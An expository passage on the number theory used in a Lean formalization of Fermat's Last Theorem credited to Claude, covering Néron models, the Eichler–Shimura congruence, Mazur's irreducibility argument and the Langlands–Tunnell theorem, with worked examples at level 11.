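The Néron model makes it possible to reduce the rational points of J₀(N) even at such a prime without losing the group law. It extends an abelian variety over the rationals to a smooth group scheme over the integers, and every rational point extends too. But the model's reduction at a bad prime may have several separate components. For an elliptic curve with a node at ℓ, the number of components, counted over a large enough field, is the exponent of ℓ in the minimal discriminant.

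Isogenous elliptic curves can have Néron models with different numbers of components at a prime. The curves y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20 and y² + y = x³ − x² are isogenous and have conductor 11. The first has minimal discriminant −11⁵, so its Néron model has five components at 11. The second has minimal discriminant −11, so its model has only one.

For the Frey curve, the exponent of every odd bad prime is a multiple of p, and so is the number of components. This was Gerhard Frey's original reason for doubting that the curve was modular. Ribet recounts that Frey wanted to compare this number with the corresponding one for J₀(N), where N is the conductor, and expected a discrepancy that would rule out modularity. Frey's argument was heuristic. Ribet's later proof also relies on the bad reduction of modular curves, but it compares several curves at two primes.

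### Constructing the representation

A newform is an eigenform, scaled to begin with q, that does not come from a smaller level. Any eigenform of level N has the same coefficients as some newform at all primes not dividing N, so it is enough to treat newforms. The construction starts with a newform f with coefficients a_n and a prime p.

1. For each n, the points of J₀(N) killed by pⁿ form a finite group with p^(2gn) elements. Consider sequences P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which pP₁ = 0 and pP_(n+1) = P_n. These sequences make up the Tate module, on which the p-adic integers act (the p-adic numbers without p in the denominator). It has rank 2g.

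2. The Galois group acts on each sequence by acting on the coordinates of its points. The Hecke operators act too, and since they have rational equations, it makes no difference whether a Galois symmetry or a Hecke operator comes first.

3. After enlarging the p-adic numbers to contain the coefficients of f, take the part of the Tate module on which every T_ℓ acts as multiplication by a_ℓ. This part is two-dimensional. One dimension corresponds to f and the other to its complex conjugate, because the loops on a surface of genus g span a space of dimension 2g, twice the dimension of the space of cusp forms. Galois symmetries commute with the Hecke operators, so they preserve this part and act on it by 2×2 matrices.

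4. Choose a basis in which all the matrix entries are integral, and reduce the entries modulo a prime above p. The result is a representation over a finite field.

The choice of basis in the fourth step can affect the reduced representation. If this representation is reducible, its matrices are upper triangular in a suitable basis, and a different choice in the fourth step can change their upper-right entries. Number theorists avoid the ambiguity by setting those entries to zero. This operation, called semisimplification, does not change an irreducible representation.

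Shimura's version of the construction replaces the two-dimensional part with an abelian variety A_f, a quotient of J₀(N). Its dimension is the degree of the field generated by the coefficients of f. When all the coefficients are ordinary integers, A_f is an elliptic curve. According to MIT's notes, this curve has conductor N, and f determines it only up to isogeny.

### The Eichler–Shimura congruence

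The construction produces a representation but does not yet connect it with the coefficients of f. The connection comes from reducing modulo a prime ℓ that divides neither N nor p. On the reduced Jacobian there is a Frobenius map F, which raises all coordinates to the ℓ-th power, and a dual map V, for which FV and VF are both multiplication by ℓ. The Eichler–Shimura congruence states that modulo ℓ

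T_ℓ = F + V.

To see why, take an elliptic curve E whose reduction modulo ℓ still has points of order ℓ. Before reduction, ℓ² points satisfy ℓP = 0. They reduce to only ℓ different points, so ℓ of them reduce to zero, and these form one of the ℓ + 1 subgroups D. For this subgroup, the map from E to E/D reduces to Frobenius, which gives the term F. The other ℓ subgroups all have the same reduction, and dividing E by any one of them gives, modulo ℓ, the curve that Frobenius sends to E. V assigns to E this curve counted ℓ times, so these ℓ subgroups together give the term V. This argument doesn't cover the supersingular curves, which have no points of order ℓ modulo ℓ, but there are finitely many of them, and two operators of this kind that agree at all other points agree everywhere.

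The trace and determinant now follow by algebra. On the two-dimensional part that belongs to f, T_ℓ is multiplication by a_ℓ, so F + V = a_ℓ. The Weil pairing, a bilinear form on the Tate module, makes V the adjoint of F, and a map and its adjoint have the same trace. The two traces add up to 2a_ℓ, the trace of multiplication by a_ℓ on a two-dimensional space. So F has trace a_ℓ. Multiplying F + V = a_ℓ by F gives

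F² − a_ℓF + ℓ = 0.

Every 2×2 matrix satisfies the same equation with its own trace and determinant in place of a_ℓ and ℓ, so the determinant of F is ℓ. Reduction modulo ℓ is one-to-one on points whose order is a power of p, and it turns the action of Frob_ℓ into F. The matrix of Frob_ℓ therefore has trace a_ℓ and determinant ℓ, as it does for elliptic curves.

At level 11 one can check this by hand. The points of the reduced curve with coordinates in the field with ℓ elements are those that F fixes, and their number is (1 − F)(1 − V) = 1 − a_ℓ + ℓ. For ℓ = 2 and a₂ = −2 this predicts five points. Modulo 2 the equation y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20 becomes

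y² + y = x³ + x².

The right side is 0 for both values of x and the left side is 0 for both values of y, so all four pairs (x, y) are points on the curve. With the point at infinity there are five. The trace is therefore 2 + 1 − 5 = −2, which is the coefficient of q² in the form.

The relation F² + 2F + 2 = 0 also gives the number of points over the field with four elements, where F² takes the place of F. The roots of X² + 2X + 2 are −1 ± i, and their squares are −2i and 2i, whose sum is 0. There should therefore be 4 + 1 − 0 = 5 points again. Indeed, neither of the two new values of x gives a solution.

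Ribet obtains some of these traces without counting points. The curve y² + y = x³ − x² has the same traces as J₀(11), because the two are isogenous. It has five obvious rational points: the point at infinity and the four with x equal to 0 or 1 and y equal to 0 or −1. They form a group and stay distinct modulo every prime ℓ other than 11, so 5 divides the number of points modulo ℓ, and a_ℓ ≡ ℓ + 1 (mod 5). By a theorem of Helmut Hasse, a_ℓ also lies between −2√ℓ and 2√ℓ. Together these conditions give a_2 = −2 and a_3 = −1. They allow both 1 and −4 for a_5, so one has to count the points modulo 5, which gives a_5 = 1.

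In Lean, Claude split the part of the Eichler–Shimura congruence that the proof needs into sixteen steps. Anthropic reports that all sixteen were in place on Day 9 (15 August) but still depended on one unproved foundational result. The proof of the final theorem was complete on the evening of 17 August, so the missing result had been proved by then.

### Lean's two definitions of modularity

Claude's definition of a modular elliptic curve, `IsModular`, matches an eigenform's coefficients with the curve's traces, as for E₄₄, and does not use Jacobians or representations. The traces come from an equation W with integer coefficients for the curve. The definition requires only that, for some such W and some eigenform of some level N, the traces and the eigenform's coefficients agree at every prime not dividing N where W has good reduction.

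The definition leaves some freedom. The equation need not be the best one available. The Frey curve's first equation, y² = x(x − A)(x + B), is always bad at 2, and using it would simply remove the condition at 2. The level need not be the conductor either. If f is the form of level 11, then

f(z) + (1 + i) f(2z)

is an eigenform of level 22. Its coefficient of q² is −2 + 1 + i = −1 + i, which is not the trace of any elliptic curve. Its coefficients at odd primes are the same as those of f, however, and 2 divides 22, so this form also shows that the curves of conductor 11 are modular.

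DDT defines modularity geometrically. Its Proposition 1.53, which Asher sets beside the Lean code, gives equivalent conditions on an elliptic curve E of conductor N. One is that there is a nonconstant map with rational coefficients from X₀(N) to E, called a modular parametrization. The others are that E is isogenous to A_f for a newform f, either on Γ₀(N) or on some congruence group (a group of substitutions like Γ₀(N)). The curve y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20 is X₀(11), so its parametrization is the identity. For y² + y = x³ − x², the parametrization is an isogeny.

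Ribet explains how matching coefficients imply the geometric conditions. The Eichler–Shimura construction gives an elliptic curve A_f whose traces are the coefficients of f, which are also the traces of E. By a theorem of Gerd Faltings, two elliptic curves over the rationals with the same traces at all primes of good reduction are isogenous. So E is isogenous to A_f, and composing the maps from X₀(N) to its Jacobian, from the Jacobian to A_f, and from A_f to E gives a parametrization of E. Asher did not find a theorem in the Lean code that makes this connection. Claude's proof does not need one, because its level lowering begins with a statement about coefficients.

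That statement is `ModularRepOfLevel`, the Lean version of modularity for a mod p representation. Given a Frey package with exponent p and a level N, it requires an eigenform f of weight 2 on Γ₀(N), an equation W with whole-number coefficients for the Frey curve, and a maximal ideal 𝔪 containing p in the ring of all algebraic integers. (Algebraic integers are the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1.) For every prime ℓ other than p that does not divide N and at which W has good reduction, the coefficient of q^ℓ in f must be an algebraic integer congruent to the trace of W modulo 𝔪.

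The ideal 𝔪 is needed because the coefficients of f may be irrational, and then there can be several ways to reduce them modulo p. For example, √2 can reduce to either 3 or 4 modulo 7, since both have square 2, and the choice of 𝔪 determines which. If the Frey curve satisfies `IsModular` with level N, it also satisfies `ModularRepOfLevel` with the same N, because equal numbers are congruent modulo any ideal.

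DDT's Definition 3.12 appears stronger than Lean's. It calls a mod p representation modular if it is isomorphic to the representation of an eigenform, meaning that a change of basis turns every matrix of one into the corresponding matrix of the other. Lean's definition compares only traces, and only at some of the primes. Asher's audit did not establish in Lean that the two conditions agree, though on paper they do for an irreducible representation with p odd.

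### Why matching traces are enough

Suppose two representations by 2×2 matrices over a finite field of odd characteristic p have the same trace at Frob_ℓ for all but finitely many primes ℓ. Each representation uses only finitely many matrices, so by Chebotarev's density theorem, every Galois symmetry acts in both representations as Frob_ℓ does for infinitely many ℓ. The traces therefore agree for every symmetry.

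The determinants must agree as well. For any 2×2 matrix M,

tr(M²) = (tr M)² − 2 det M.

If M is the matrix of a symmetry, M² is the matrix of that symmetry applied twice, so its trace also agrees in the two representations. Since p is odd, we can divide by 2 to get the determinant, det M = ((tr M)² − tr(M²))/2. For example, the Frobenius matrix at 2 for level 11 has trace −2 and its square has trace 0, so its determinant is (4 − 0)/2 = 2. The trace and determinant give the characteristic polynomial. By a theorem of Richard Brauer and Cecil Nesbitt, two representations whose characteristic polynomials agree for every symmetry have the same semisimplification.

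When p = 2, the division is impossible and the conclusion is false. The field with four elements contains a cube root of 1 other than 1, which we call ω. Over this field, the 2 × 2 matrices I and ωI both have trace 0, because 1 + 1 = 0. A group of order 3 can act trivially or through the powers of ωI, and the traces are the same for both actions.

Anthropic's excerpts show that Claude needed this argument on Day 7, while planning the proof of a statement in which the coefficients of an eigenform are congruent to ℓ^i times the traces of an elliptic curve, for some exponent i. The determinants on the two sides are ℓ and ℓ^(1+2i), which can agree for all the relevant ℓ only if p − 1 divides 2i. For p = 17, this means that i is a multiple of 8. The statement assumed only that the traces matched, and Claude first asked whether the determinants could still differ. It then saw that the statement's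 assumption p ≠ 2 rules this out. Since the curve's representation was irreducible, Claude could conclude that the two representations were isomorphic, up to the factor ℓ^i.

That last step needs irreducibility, as the two curves of conductor 11 show when p = 5. Their traces are identical, and both semisimplifications have diagonal entries 1 and ℓ at Frob_ℓ. But the exponent of 11 in the minimal discriminant is 5 for one curve and 1 for the other. By the ramification criterion from Tate's theorem, the first curve's mod 5 representation is unramified at 11 and the second's is ramified there, so the two representations are not isomorphic. For the Frey curve, Mazur's theorem rules this out by showing that the mod p representation is irreducible.

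## Irreducibility of the mod p representation: Mazur's theorem

The proof ends at level 2, where there are no cusp forms of weight 2. There is, however, a modular form of weight 2 and level 2 that is not a cusp form, the Eisenstein series

1/24 + q + q² + 4q³ + q⁴ + 6q⁵ + …

There is an Eisenstein series of weight 2 and level 2 whose coefficient of q^ℓ is ℓ + 1 for every odd prime ℓ. If the mod p representation of the Frey curve were reducible, its Frobenius traces at ℓ would also be ℓ + 1 modulo p, so they would match this series and there would be no contradiction at level 2. Merel, in *Mazur’s work with the Eisenstein ideal*, notes that the form of level 2 is sure to be a cusp form only if the representation is irreducible. Ribet's level lowering theorem also assumes irreducibility.

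### From a preserved line to a rational point

Suppose the mod p representation of a semistable elliptic curve E preserves a line. In a basis whose first vector lies on this line, all the matrices are upper triangular. Each diagonal entry is a character, a function from Galois symmetries to nonzero numbers modulo p that respects multiplication. The product of the two characters is the determinant χ, which describes how each symmetry acts on the p-th roots of 1.

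For a semistable curve, one of the characters is trivial and the other is χ. Tate's description of the curve at a node shows that both are unramified at every prime other than p. At p, one is unramified and the other is χ times an unramified character. So one of them is unramified at every prime and corresponds to an extension of the rationals in which no prime ramifies. Hermann Minkowski proved that the only such extension is the field of rationals itself. This character is therefore trivial, and the trace at Frob_ℓ is 1 + ℓ.

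If the symmetries act trivially on the preserved line, its nonzero points are rational points of order p on E. If they act on it through χ, we divide E by the line. The points P with pP = 0 then map to a group of order p on the quotient curve. The symmetries act trivially on that group, so the quotient has a rational point of order p.

The curve y² + y = x³ − x² − 7820x − 263580, of conductor 11, is an example of the second possibility for p = 5. Its only rational point is the one at infinity, but its mod 5 representation preserves a line. The quotient of the curve by that line is y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20, which has five rational points.

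The lecture notes *Mazur's theorem* (2025) show that a reducible Frey curve would also have its rational point on a quotient. Since the representation ramifies at 2, some symmetry acts as the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which preserves only one line. By Tate's description, Frob₂ multiplies the points of this line by 2 or −2. If these points were rational, 2 or −2 would equal 1 modulo p, which is impossible for p ≥ 5. The quotient is also semistable and has the same bad primes, because isogenies preserve both properties.

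The notes also cover invariant lines that might appear only over a field larger than the one with p elements. Complex conjugation has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it preserves exactly two lines, and both are already defined over the field with p elements. If the Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible, it therefore stays irreducible over every larger field.

It remains to show that the quotient has no rational point of order p. Mazur's torsion theorem, which Levi had conjectured in 1908, lists the fifteen possible groups of rational torsion points on an elliptic curve over the rationals. If a curve has four rational points with 2P = 0, as the Frey curve and its quotient do, the group has 4, 8, 12 or 16 elements. No prime p ≥ 5 divides any of these numbers, so the quotient has no rational point of order p. The blueprint from Imperial College London deduces irreducibility from the torsion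 theorem in this way, but Claude had to prove the part of the theorem that it used.

### Points of order 19

Claude proved one case with explicit equations. A curve with a rational point of order at least 4 can be written in Tate's normal form,

y² + (1 − c)xy − by = x³ − bx²,

with the point at (0, 0). If the point has order 19, the rational numbers b and c satisfy a polynomial equation F₁₉(b, c) = 0. This equation describes a complicated curve, but that curve maps to X₀(19), which has genus 1. The LMFDB gives an equation for X₀(19):

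y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15.

The map in Claude's proof is x = N/D and y = (S − D²)/(2D²), where N, D and S depend on b and c. To check that it lands on the right curve, multiply the equation by 4 and complete the square:

(2y + 1)² = 4x³ + 4x² − 36x − 59.

Since 2y + 1 = S/D², this becomes

S² = D(4N³ + 4N²D − 36ND² − 59D³).

Anthropic reports that Claude did this check early on Day 2, while reviewing the Lean statements, and finished the case of order 19 that day. Claude found that the last identity holds whenever F₁₉(b, c) = 0, and that the map is valid when D is not zero.

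The target curve has only three rational points: infinity, (5, 9) and (5, −10). The last two work because 9² + 9 and (−10)² − 10 both equal 90, as does 125 + 25 − 45 − 15. Two of the three are the cusps of X₀(19), which do not correspond to elliptic curves. The third corresponds to the curve

y² + y = x³ − 38x + 90

and its quadratic twists, whose representations differ from its own only by signs. This curve does have a rational subgroup of order 19, but the points in the subgroup aren't rational. Modulo 2 the curve has three points, so Frob₂ has trace 0 and determinant 2. It must multiply the points of the subgroup by a number whose square is −2 modulo 19, which is 6 or −6. Changing the sign never gives 1, so neither the curve nor any twist has a rational point of order 19.

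The example also shows why semistability matters. The curve has conductor 361 = 19², so its reduction mod 19 has a cusp and the curve is not semistable. Its rational subgroup of order 19 doesn't lead to a rational point of order 19 on a quotient.

### Two primes and two cusps

For larger p, the equations of X₀(p) soon become unmanageable. Mazur (1977), in *Modular curves and the Eisenstein ideal*, avoids them by studying how a rational point would reduce modulo different primes. Let E now be a semistable curve with a rational point P of order p, where p is 11 or at least 17. (Mazur first proves that such a curve is semistable, but here we already know it.)

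If E had good reduction at 3, its reduction would have at most 7 points by Hasse's bound, since 3 + 1 + 2√3 is less than 8. But P still has order p after reduction, so E must have a node at 3. The identity component of the Néron model, which is the component containing zero, then has only 2 or 4 points over the field with 3 elements, so P must reduce to a different component.

Mazur shows that P also avoids the identity component at every other bad prime. If P reduced into that component at a bad prime ℓ, then p would divide its number of points, which is ℓ − 1 or ℓ + 1. This rules out ℓ = 2 and ℓ = p, but not every larger prime. For example, p = 17 and ℓ = 67 satisfy the condition because 68 = 4 · 17.

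The curve E and the subgroup generated by P define a rational point x on X₀(p). Since E has a node modulo 3 and modulo ℓ, x reduces to a cusp at both primes. When p is prime, X₀(p) has only two cusps, 0 and ∞. The point x reduces to ∞ if the subgroup lies outside the identity component and to 0 if it lies inside. So x reduces to ∞ modulo 3 and to 0 modulo ℓ.

This is not yet a contradiction, since a rational number can also have unrelated remainders modulo two primes. To get one, Mazur uses a map f from X₀(p) to an abelian variety J̃ with only finitely many rational points, with f(∞) = 0. Every rational point of J̃ is then a torsion point, and distinct rational torsion points remain distinct after reduction modulo 3 or ℓ. Comparing reductions modulo 3 therefore gives f(x) = f(∞) = 0, and comparing them modulo ℓ gives f(x) = f(0), so f(0) = 0. But f(0) is the image of the cuspidal class 0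 − ∞, the difference between the two cusps, and this image is not zero.

### The cuspidal class and the Eisenstein quotient

The order of the cuspidal class in J₀(p) comes from the product

Δ(z) = q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴ …,

a modular form of weight 12 with no zeros in the upper half-plane. The quotient Δ(z)/Δ(pz) is a function on X₀(p) with a zero of order p − 1 at the cusp 0 and a pole of the same order at ∞. Multiplying the cuspidal class by p − 1 therefore gives zero. The function is also an exact d-th power on X₀(p), where d is the greatest common divisor of p − 1 and 12, but it is not a higher power. The order of the class is therefore n = (p − 1)/d, which is the numerator of (p − 1)/12.

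| p | (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms | Order n of the cuspidal class | Genus of X₀(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 5/6 | 5 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 | 4/3 | 4 | 1 |
| 19 | 3/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 23 | 11/6 | 11 | 2 |
| 29 | 7/3 | 7 | 2 |
| 31 | 5/2 | 5 | 2 |
| 37 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The class is zero for 5, 7 and 13, so the argument works only for 11 and for primes from 17 onwards, where (p − 1)/12 is greater than 1. Buzzard's Xena post gives the range as p ≥ 17, which differs only by omitting 11, a case that flt-regular covers. Mazur and John Tate had earlier proved the case of 13 separately. According to Merel, they showed that the Jacobian of X₁(13), the curve that classifies elliptic curves with a point of order 13, has exactly 19 rational points. Only six of these come from X₁(13), and all six are cusps.

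J₀(p) itself cannot usually serve as J̃, because it often has infinitely many rational points. The smallest prime for which this happens is 37. Up to isogeny, J₀(37) is the product of the curves

y² + y = x³ − x and y² + y = x³ + x² − 23x − 50.

The first curve has infinitely many rational points and the second has three. Mazur needed a way to keep the second and discard the first.

He separates them by comparing their eigenforms with an Eisenstein series of level p, whose coefficient of q^ℓ is again ℓ + 1 for every prime ℓ ≠ p. The Eisenstein ideal consists of the combinations of Hecke operators that would send this series to zero. It contains T_ℓ − (ℓ + 1) for each such ℓ, and 1 + w, where w is the symmetry of X₀(p) that swaps the two cusps. The Eisenstein quotient J̃ is the part of J₀(p) that corresponds to eigenforms congruent to this series modulo primes dividing n.

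At level 37, n is 3. The second curve belongs to J̃, and its traces at 2 and 3 are 0 and 1, which agree with 2 + 1 and 3 + 1 modulo 3. The first curve has traces −2 and −3 at the same primes, so T₂ − 3 acts on it as −5 and T₃ − 4 acts as −7. Since (−3)(−5) + 2(−7) = 1, some element of the Eisenstein ideal acts on the first curve as the identity, and the curve therefore does not belong to J̃.

The same calculation shows why the cuspidal class has nonzero image in J̃ when n > 1. Each T_ℓ with ℓ ≠ p sends a cusp to ℓ + 1 copies of itself, so T_ℓ − (ℓ + 1) sends the cuspidal class to zero. So does 1 + w, because w reverses the class's sign. The whole Eisenstein ideal therefore sends the class to zero. But some element of the ideal acts as the identity on the kernel of J₀(p) → J̃. If the class were in the kernel, that element would send it both to itself and to zero, which is impossible because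 the class is nonzero for n > 1.

The hardest part is to prove that J̃ has only finitely many rational points. Mazur uses descent, a method that goes back to Fermat. The rational points of J̃ form a finitely generated group, so if there were infinitely many, then for any prime r dividing n, some points of infinite order would not be r times another rational point. Dividing such a point by r requires a larger field. The r-torsion linked to the Eisenstein ideal is built from pieces on which Galois symmetries act either trivially or as they do on the r-th roots of 1. Since J̃ has bad reduction only at p, very few such fields are possible, and counting them rules out points of infinite order.

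Mazur also proves that the rational points of J̃ form a cyclic group of order n, generated by the image of the cuspidal class. The argument for torsion points needs only finiteness, which is what Claude proved. On the morning of Day 5, the agents estimated in their plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks. According to Anthropic, the platform marked the finiteness theorem as proved at about 9:40 that evening.

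### Reducing torsion points and gluing line bundles

The two-cusp argument also depends on the fact that distinct rational torsion points stay distinct modulo an odd prime ℓ of good reduction (injectivity of specialization). Near the zero of an elliptic curve, one coordinate t describes the points, with t = 0 at zero. A point that reduces to zero has t divisible by ℓ. Multiplying the point by a number m gives a point with coordinate mt plus higher-order terms. If m is not divisible by ℓ, mt is the ℓ-adically largest term, so the result can be zero only if t is zero. If m = ℓ, a nonzero t could give zero only if a term in t^ℓ cancelled ℓt, which is impossible because ℓ is odd and divides t, so a higher power of ℓ divides t^ℓ than divides ℓt. The proof for abelian varieties uses the same idea with more coordinates.

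The restriction to odd primes is necessary because, in the multiplicative group, 1 and −1 are different torsion points that coincide modulo 2. The restriction to torsion points is also necessary, since 1 and 4 coincide modulo 3. Because of this second restriction, Mazur needs J̃ to have finitely many rational points.

For the specialization step, Claude also had to classify line bundles on the reduction of X₀(p) modulo p. A line bundle assigns a one-dimensional vector space to each point of a curve in an algebraic way. Formal sums of points on a smooth curve give line bundles, and sums that are equal in the Jacobian give the same bundle. Mathematicians can use line bundles to study the Jacobian even after the curve becomes singular.

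Modulo p, X₀(p) consists of two projective lines glued together at s points. On an affine piece containing all these points, let u be a coordinate on one line and v a coordinate on the other, with the point u = aᵢ glued to the point v = bᵢ for each i. A function on this piece is a pair of polynomials (g(u), h(v)) such that g(aᵢ) = h(bᵢ) for every i.

Line bundles on this piece need not be trivial, and on Day 5 this had blocked Claude's first approach. Claude got around it with a theorem of John Milnor about modules over rings of such pairs, known as Milnor patching. The theorem builds a line bundle on the glued piece from one on each line and a way to identify them at the glued points. Every line bundle on an affine line is trivial, so only the identifications matter. At each glued point, an identification is multiplication by a nonzero number λᵢ. The sections of the resulting bundle are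 the pairs that satisfy

g(aᵢ) = λᵢh(bᵢ) for every i.

Rescaling g or h multiplies all the λᵢ by the same number and does not change the bundle, so the bundle is determined by s nonzero numbers up to a common factor. On the full projective lines, these numbers also classify the bundles of degree 0 on each line. For instance, modulo 11 the two lines of X₀(11) meet at two points, so the ratio λ₁/λ₂ determines such a bundle. Over the field with 11 elements there are ten such bundles, one for each nonzero ratio.

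### From the bad primes to a contradiction

The two-cusp argument shows only that P lies outside the identity component at every bad prime. Mazur needs another argument to rule out the existence of P, and Laga (2020) gives a compact account of that argument in *Proof of Theorem A*.

At a bad prime ℓ, the points Q with pQ = 0 that reduce into the identity component form a line that does not contain P. Galois symmetries over the ℓ-adic numbers preserve both this line and the line through P, so the matrices of the Galois action are diagonal in a suitable basis. The same is true at p, even if E has good reduction there.

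Let K be the field generated by the p-th roots of 1, and let L be the field generated by the coordinates of the points Q with pQ = 0. Over K, both diagonal entries of the matrices are 1, so L has degree 1 or p over K. Because the matrices become diagonal at p and at every bad prime, L is unramified everywhere over K.

By class field theory, an unramified extension of degree p corresponds to a quotient of order p of the class group of K. When p is regular, there is no such quotient. For irregular primes, Mazur uses Jacques Herbrand's theorem, which gives more detail about the class group than Kummer's test. The relevant part of the group splits into pieces according to how the Galois symmetries act, and the theorem links certain pieces to individual Bernoulli numbers. L could come only from the piece linked to B₂ = 1/6. Since p does not divide the numerator, 1, that piece is trivial and L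 equals K.

The matrices are therefore diagonal over the rationals as well, and Galois symmetries preserve a second line in E, on which they act through χ. Dividing E by this line gives another curve E₁, and P becomes a rational point of order p on it. The same argument applies to E₁, so the process continues forever:

E → E₁ → E₂ → …

Each curve in the chain, with its point of order p, gives a rational point of X₁(p). X₁(p) maps to X₀(p) and then to J̃, and only finitely many points of X₁(p) have the same image in J̃. X₁(p) therefore has only finitely many rational points, so two curves in the chain must be isomorphic.

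Following the chain from one of these curves to the other gives a map from a curve to itself whose degree is a power of p. Over the rationals, the only such maps are multiplication by integers, so this one is multiplication by a power of p, up to sign, and it sends the point of order p to zero. This is a contradiction, because each map in the chain sends the point of order p to another point of order p.

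*Mazur's theorem* uses a different argument to show that the chain ends. If the chain continued forever, the trace of E at a prime ℓ of good reduction would be ℓ + 1, which exceeds Hasse's bound of 2√ℓ.

### Why Claude did not need a formal immersion

Mathematicians often cite a different paper, Mazur's 1978 paper on rational isogenies, for the irreducibility of the Frey curve's representation. Its main theorem concerns rational subgroups, whose individual points need not be rational. Merel lists the possible orders of these subgroups. The prime orders are the primes up to 19 and 37, 43, 67 and 163.

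The 1978 proof also maps X₀(p) to J̃, but it needs only one odd bad prime ℓ. Suppose x reduces modulo ℓ to a cusp, say ∞. As before, injectivity of specialization gives f(x) = f(∞). The proof then shows that x = ∞, which is impossible because x comes from an elliptic curve.

The map f is a formal immersion at the cusp modulo ℓ, so two points that reduce to the cusp modulo ℓ and have the same image under f must be equal. For a map from a smooth curve, this condition means that the derivative at the cusp is nonzero modulo ℓ. Without it, f(x) = f(∞) need not imply x = ∞. For example, the map t ↦ t² is not a formal immersion at t = 0, because its derivative is zero there, and it sends both 3 and −3 to 9, even though they are distinct points that reduce to 0 modulo 3.

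To check the condition for X₀(p), Mazur had to translate it into a statement about the coefficients of modular forms modulo ℓ. The 1977 argument doesn't have to recover x from f(x). It uses two primes at which x reduces to different cusps, and requires only that f(0) and f(∞) differ. But it also requires Herbrand's theorem and the infinite chain, and it has to start from a rational point of order p, which a reducible representation already provides for a semistable curve.

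About five hours after Claude finished the irreducibility proof, a human reviewer's remark led it to check which of Mazur's arguments it had followed. Claude reread the statements and identified the argument as the 1977 proof in part III, section 5 of Mazur's paper. It found separate statements for the finiteness of J̃'s rational points, the survival of the cuspidal class and the injectivity of specialization, and it found no use of a formal immersion.

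### What Claude proved

On Day 5, Claude finished proving that the mod p representation of the Frey curve of a Frey package is irreducible for p ≥ 17. This result is much narrower than Mazur's torsion theorem, which covers every elliptic curve over the rationals and includes composite orders that Daniel Kubert had already settled. Claude did not need the full list of fifteen possible torsion groups, the 1978 isogeny theorem or the exact number of rational points on J̃.

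## The starting point at the prime 3: the Langlands–Tunnell theorem

To prove that the Frey curve is modular, Wiles needed a prime p for which the curve's mod p representation was already known to be modular. An elliptic curve has a mod p representation for every prime p, so he could choose a prime unrelated to the exponent in Fermat's equation. He chose 3 because Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved a theorem around 1980 that applies to mod 3 representations. *Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, an exposition of what Wiles announced in Cambridge, describes how their theorem reduces the modularity of elliptic curves to a conjecture about lifting.

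### Why the prime 3 is special

The group GL₂(F₃) consists of the invertible 2×2 matrices over the field with 3 elements. It has 48 elements, since the first column can be any of the 8 nonzero vectors and the second any of the 6 vectors outside the first column's line. Each matrix permutes the four lines through zero in the plane over this field. Only the identity matrix I and −I fix all four lines, so the matrices produce 48/2 = 24 different permutations, which is every permutation of four lines. If we treat each matrix and its negative as the same, GL₂(F₃) therefore becomes S₄, the group of permutations of four objects.

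S₄ is solvable, meaning that it breaks into commutative pieces. The even permutations form a subgroup A₄ of index 2. Inside A₄, the identity and the three permutations that swap two pairs form a commutative subgroup of index 3. Class field theory describes extensions of number fields with commutative Galois groups, and Langlands's methods can handle a solvable group one step at a time. At the prime 5 the corresponding group is S₅, which is not solvable, and the groups for larger primes are not solvable either. At the prime 2 the group is solvable, but the Frey curve's points with 2P = 0 are all rational, so its mod 2 representation is trivial and therefore reducible.

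The prime 3 has a second advantage, which is that its matrices lift to complex ones. Two matrices generate GL₂(F₃): A, with rows (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), and B, with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). Lift A to the matrix with the same entries, now read as ordinary integers, and lift B to the matrix with rows

(1, −1) and (−√−2, −1 + √−2).

The entries of the lifted matrices lie in Z[√−2], the ring of numbers m + n√−2 with m and n integers. In this ring 3 = (1 + √−2)(1 − √−2). Modulo 1 + √−2, the number √−2 is congruent to −1, and the matrices reduce to A and B.

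For this to define a lift of the whole group, the lifted matrices must satisfy every relation between A and B. All of those relations follow from

A³ = I, B⁴ = −I and (AB⁻¹)² = I,

where −I commutes with everything and has square I. The lifts satisfy the same equations. For instance, the lift of B has trace √−2 and determinant −1, so B² = √−2 B + I. Squaring gives B⁴ = −2B² + 2√−2 B + I = −I.

Composing the mod 3 representation with this lift gives a complex representation ρ of the Galois group. ρ has finite image, and its traces at Frobenius elements are congruent to the curve's Frobenius traces modulo 1 + √−2.

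The curve y² + y = x³ − x², of conductor 11, can serve as an example. Its traces are −2 at 2, −2 at 7, 0 at 19 and 0 at 29. Modulo 3, the matrix of Frob₂ has trace 1 and determinant −1, so its characteristic polynomial is X² − X − 1. This has no root modulo 3. Frob₂ therefore preserves no line, and the representation is irreducible. The complex matrices depend on how Frobenius permutes the four lines:

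| Effect on the four lines | Determinant | Trace of the complex matrix | Smallest prime for this curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles all four | −1 | √−2 or −√−2 | 2 |
| Cycles three and fixes one | 1 | 1 or −1 | 7 |
| Swaps two pairs | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Swaps two and fixes two | −1 | 0 | 29 |

The matrices I and −I, which fix every line, have traces 2 and −2. At the prime 2 the complex trace is −√−2, because it must reduce to 1.

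### The weight-1 form

The Langlands–Tunnell theorem turns ρ into a modular form g of weight 1. Let ε(δ) be 1 if δ leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, −1 if it leaves remainder 2, and 0 if 3 divides it. For the substitutions in Γ₀(N), where N is the level of g, the form satisfies

g((αz + β)/(γz + δ)) = ε(δ)(γz + δ) g(z).

The factor ε is necessary because the substitution with α = δ = −1 and β = γ = 0 leaves z unchanged, so without ε the equation would become g = −g. Since ε(−1) = −1, the two signs cancel. On the Galois side, ε(ℓ) is the determinant of ρ at Frob_ℓ, and ρ sends complex conjugation to a matrix of determinant −1. Number theorists call such a representation odd.

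The theorem states that an odd, irreducible representation of the Galois group of the rationals by 2×2 complex matrices comes from an eigenform of weight 1 if its image is finite and solvable. At each prime ℓ not dividing N, the coefficient b_ℓ of the eigenform is the trace of ρ at Frob_ℓ. For the curve of conductor 11, the form begins q − √−2 q² + …

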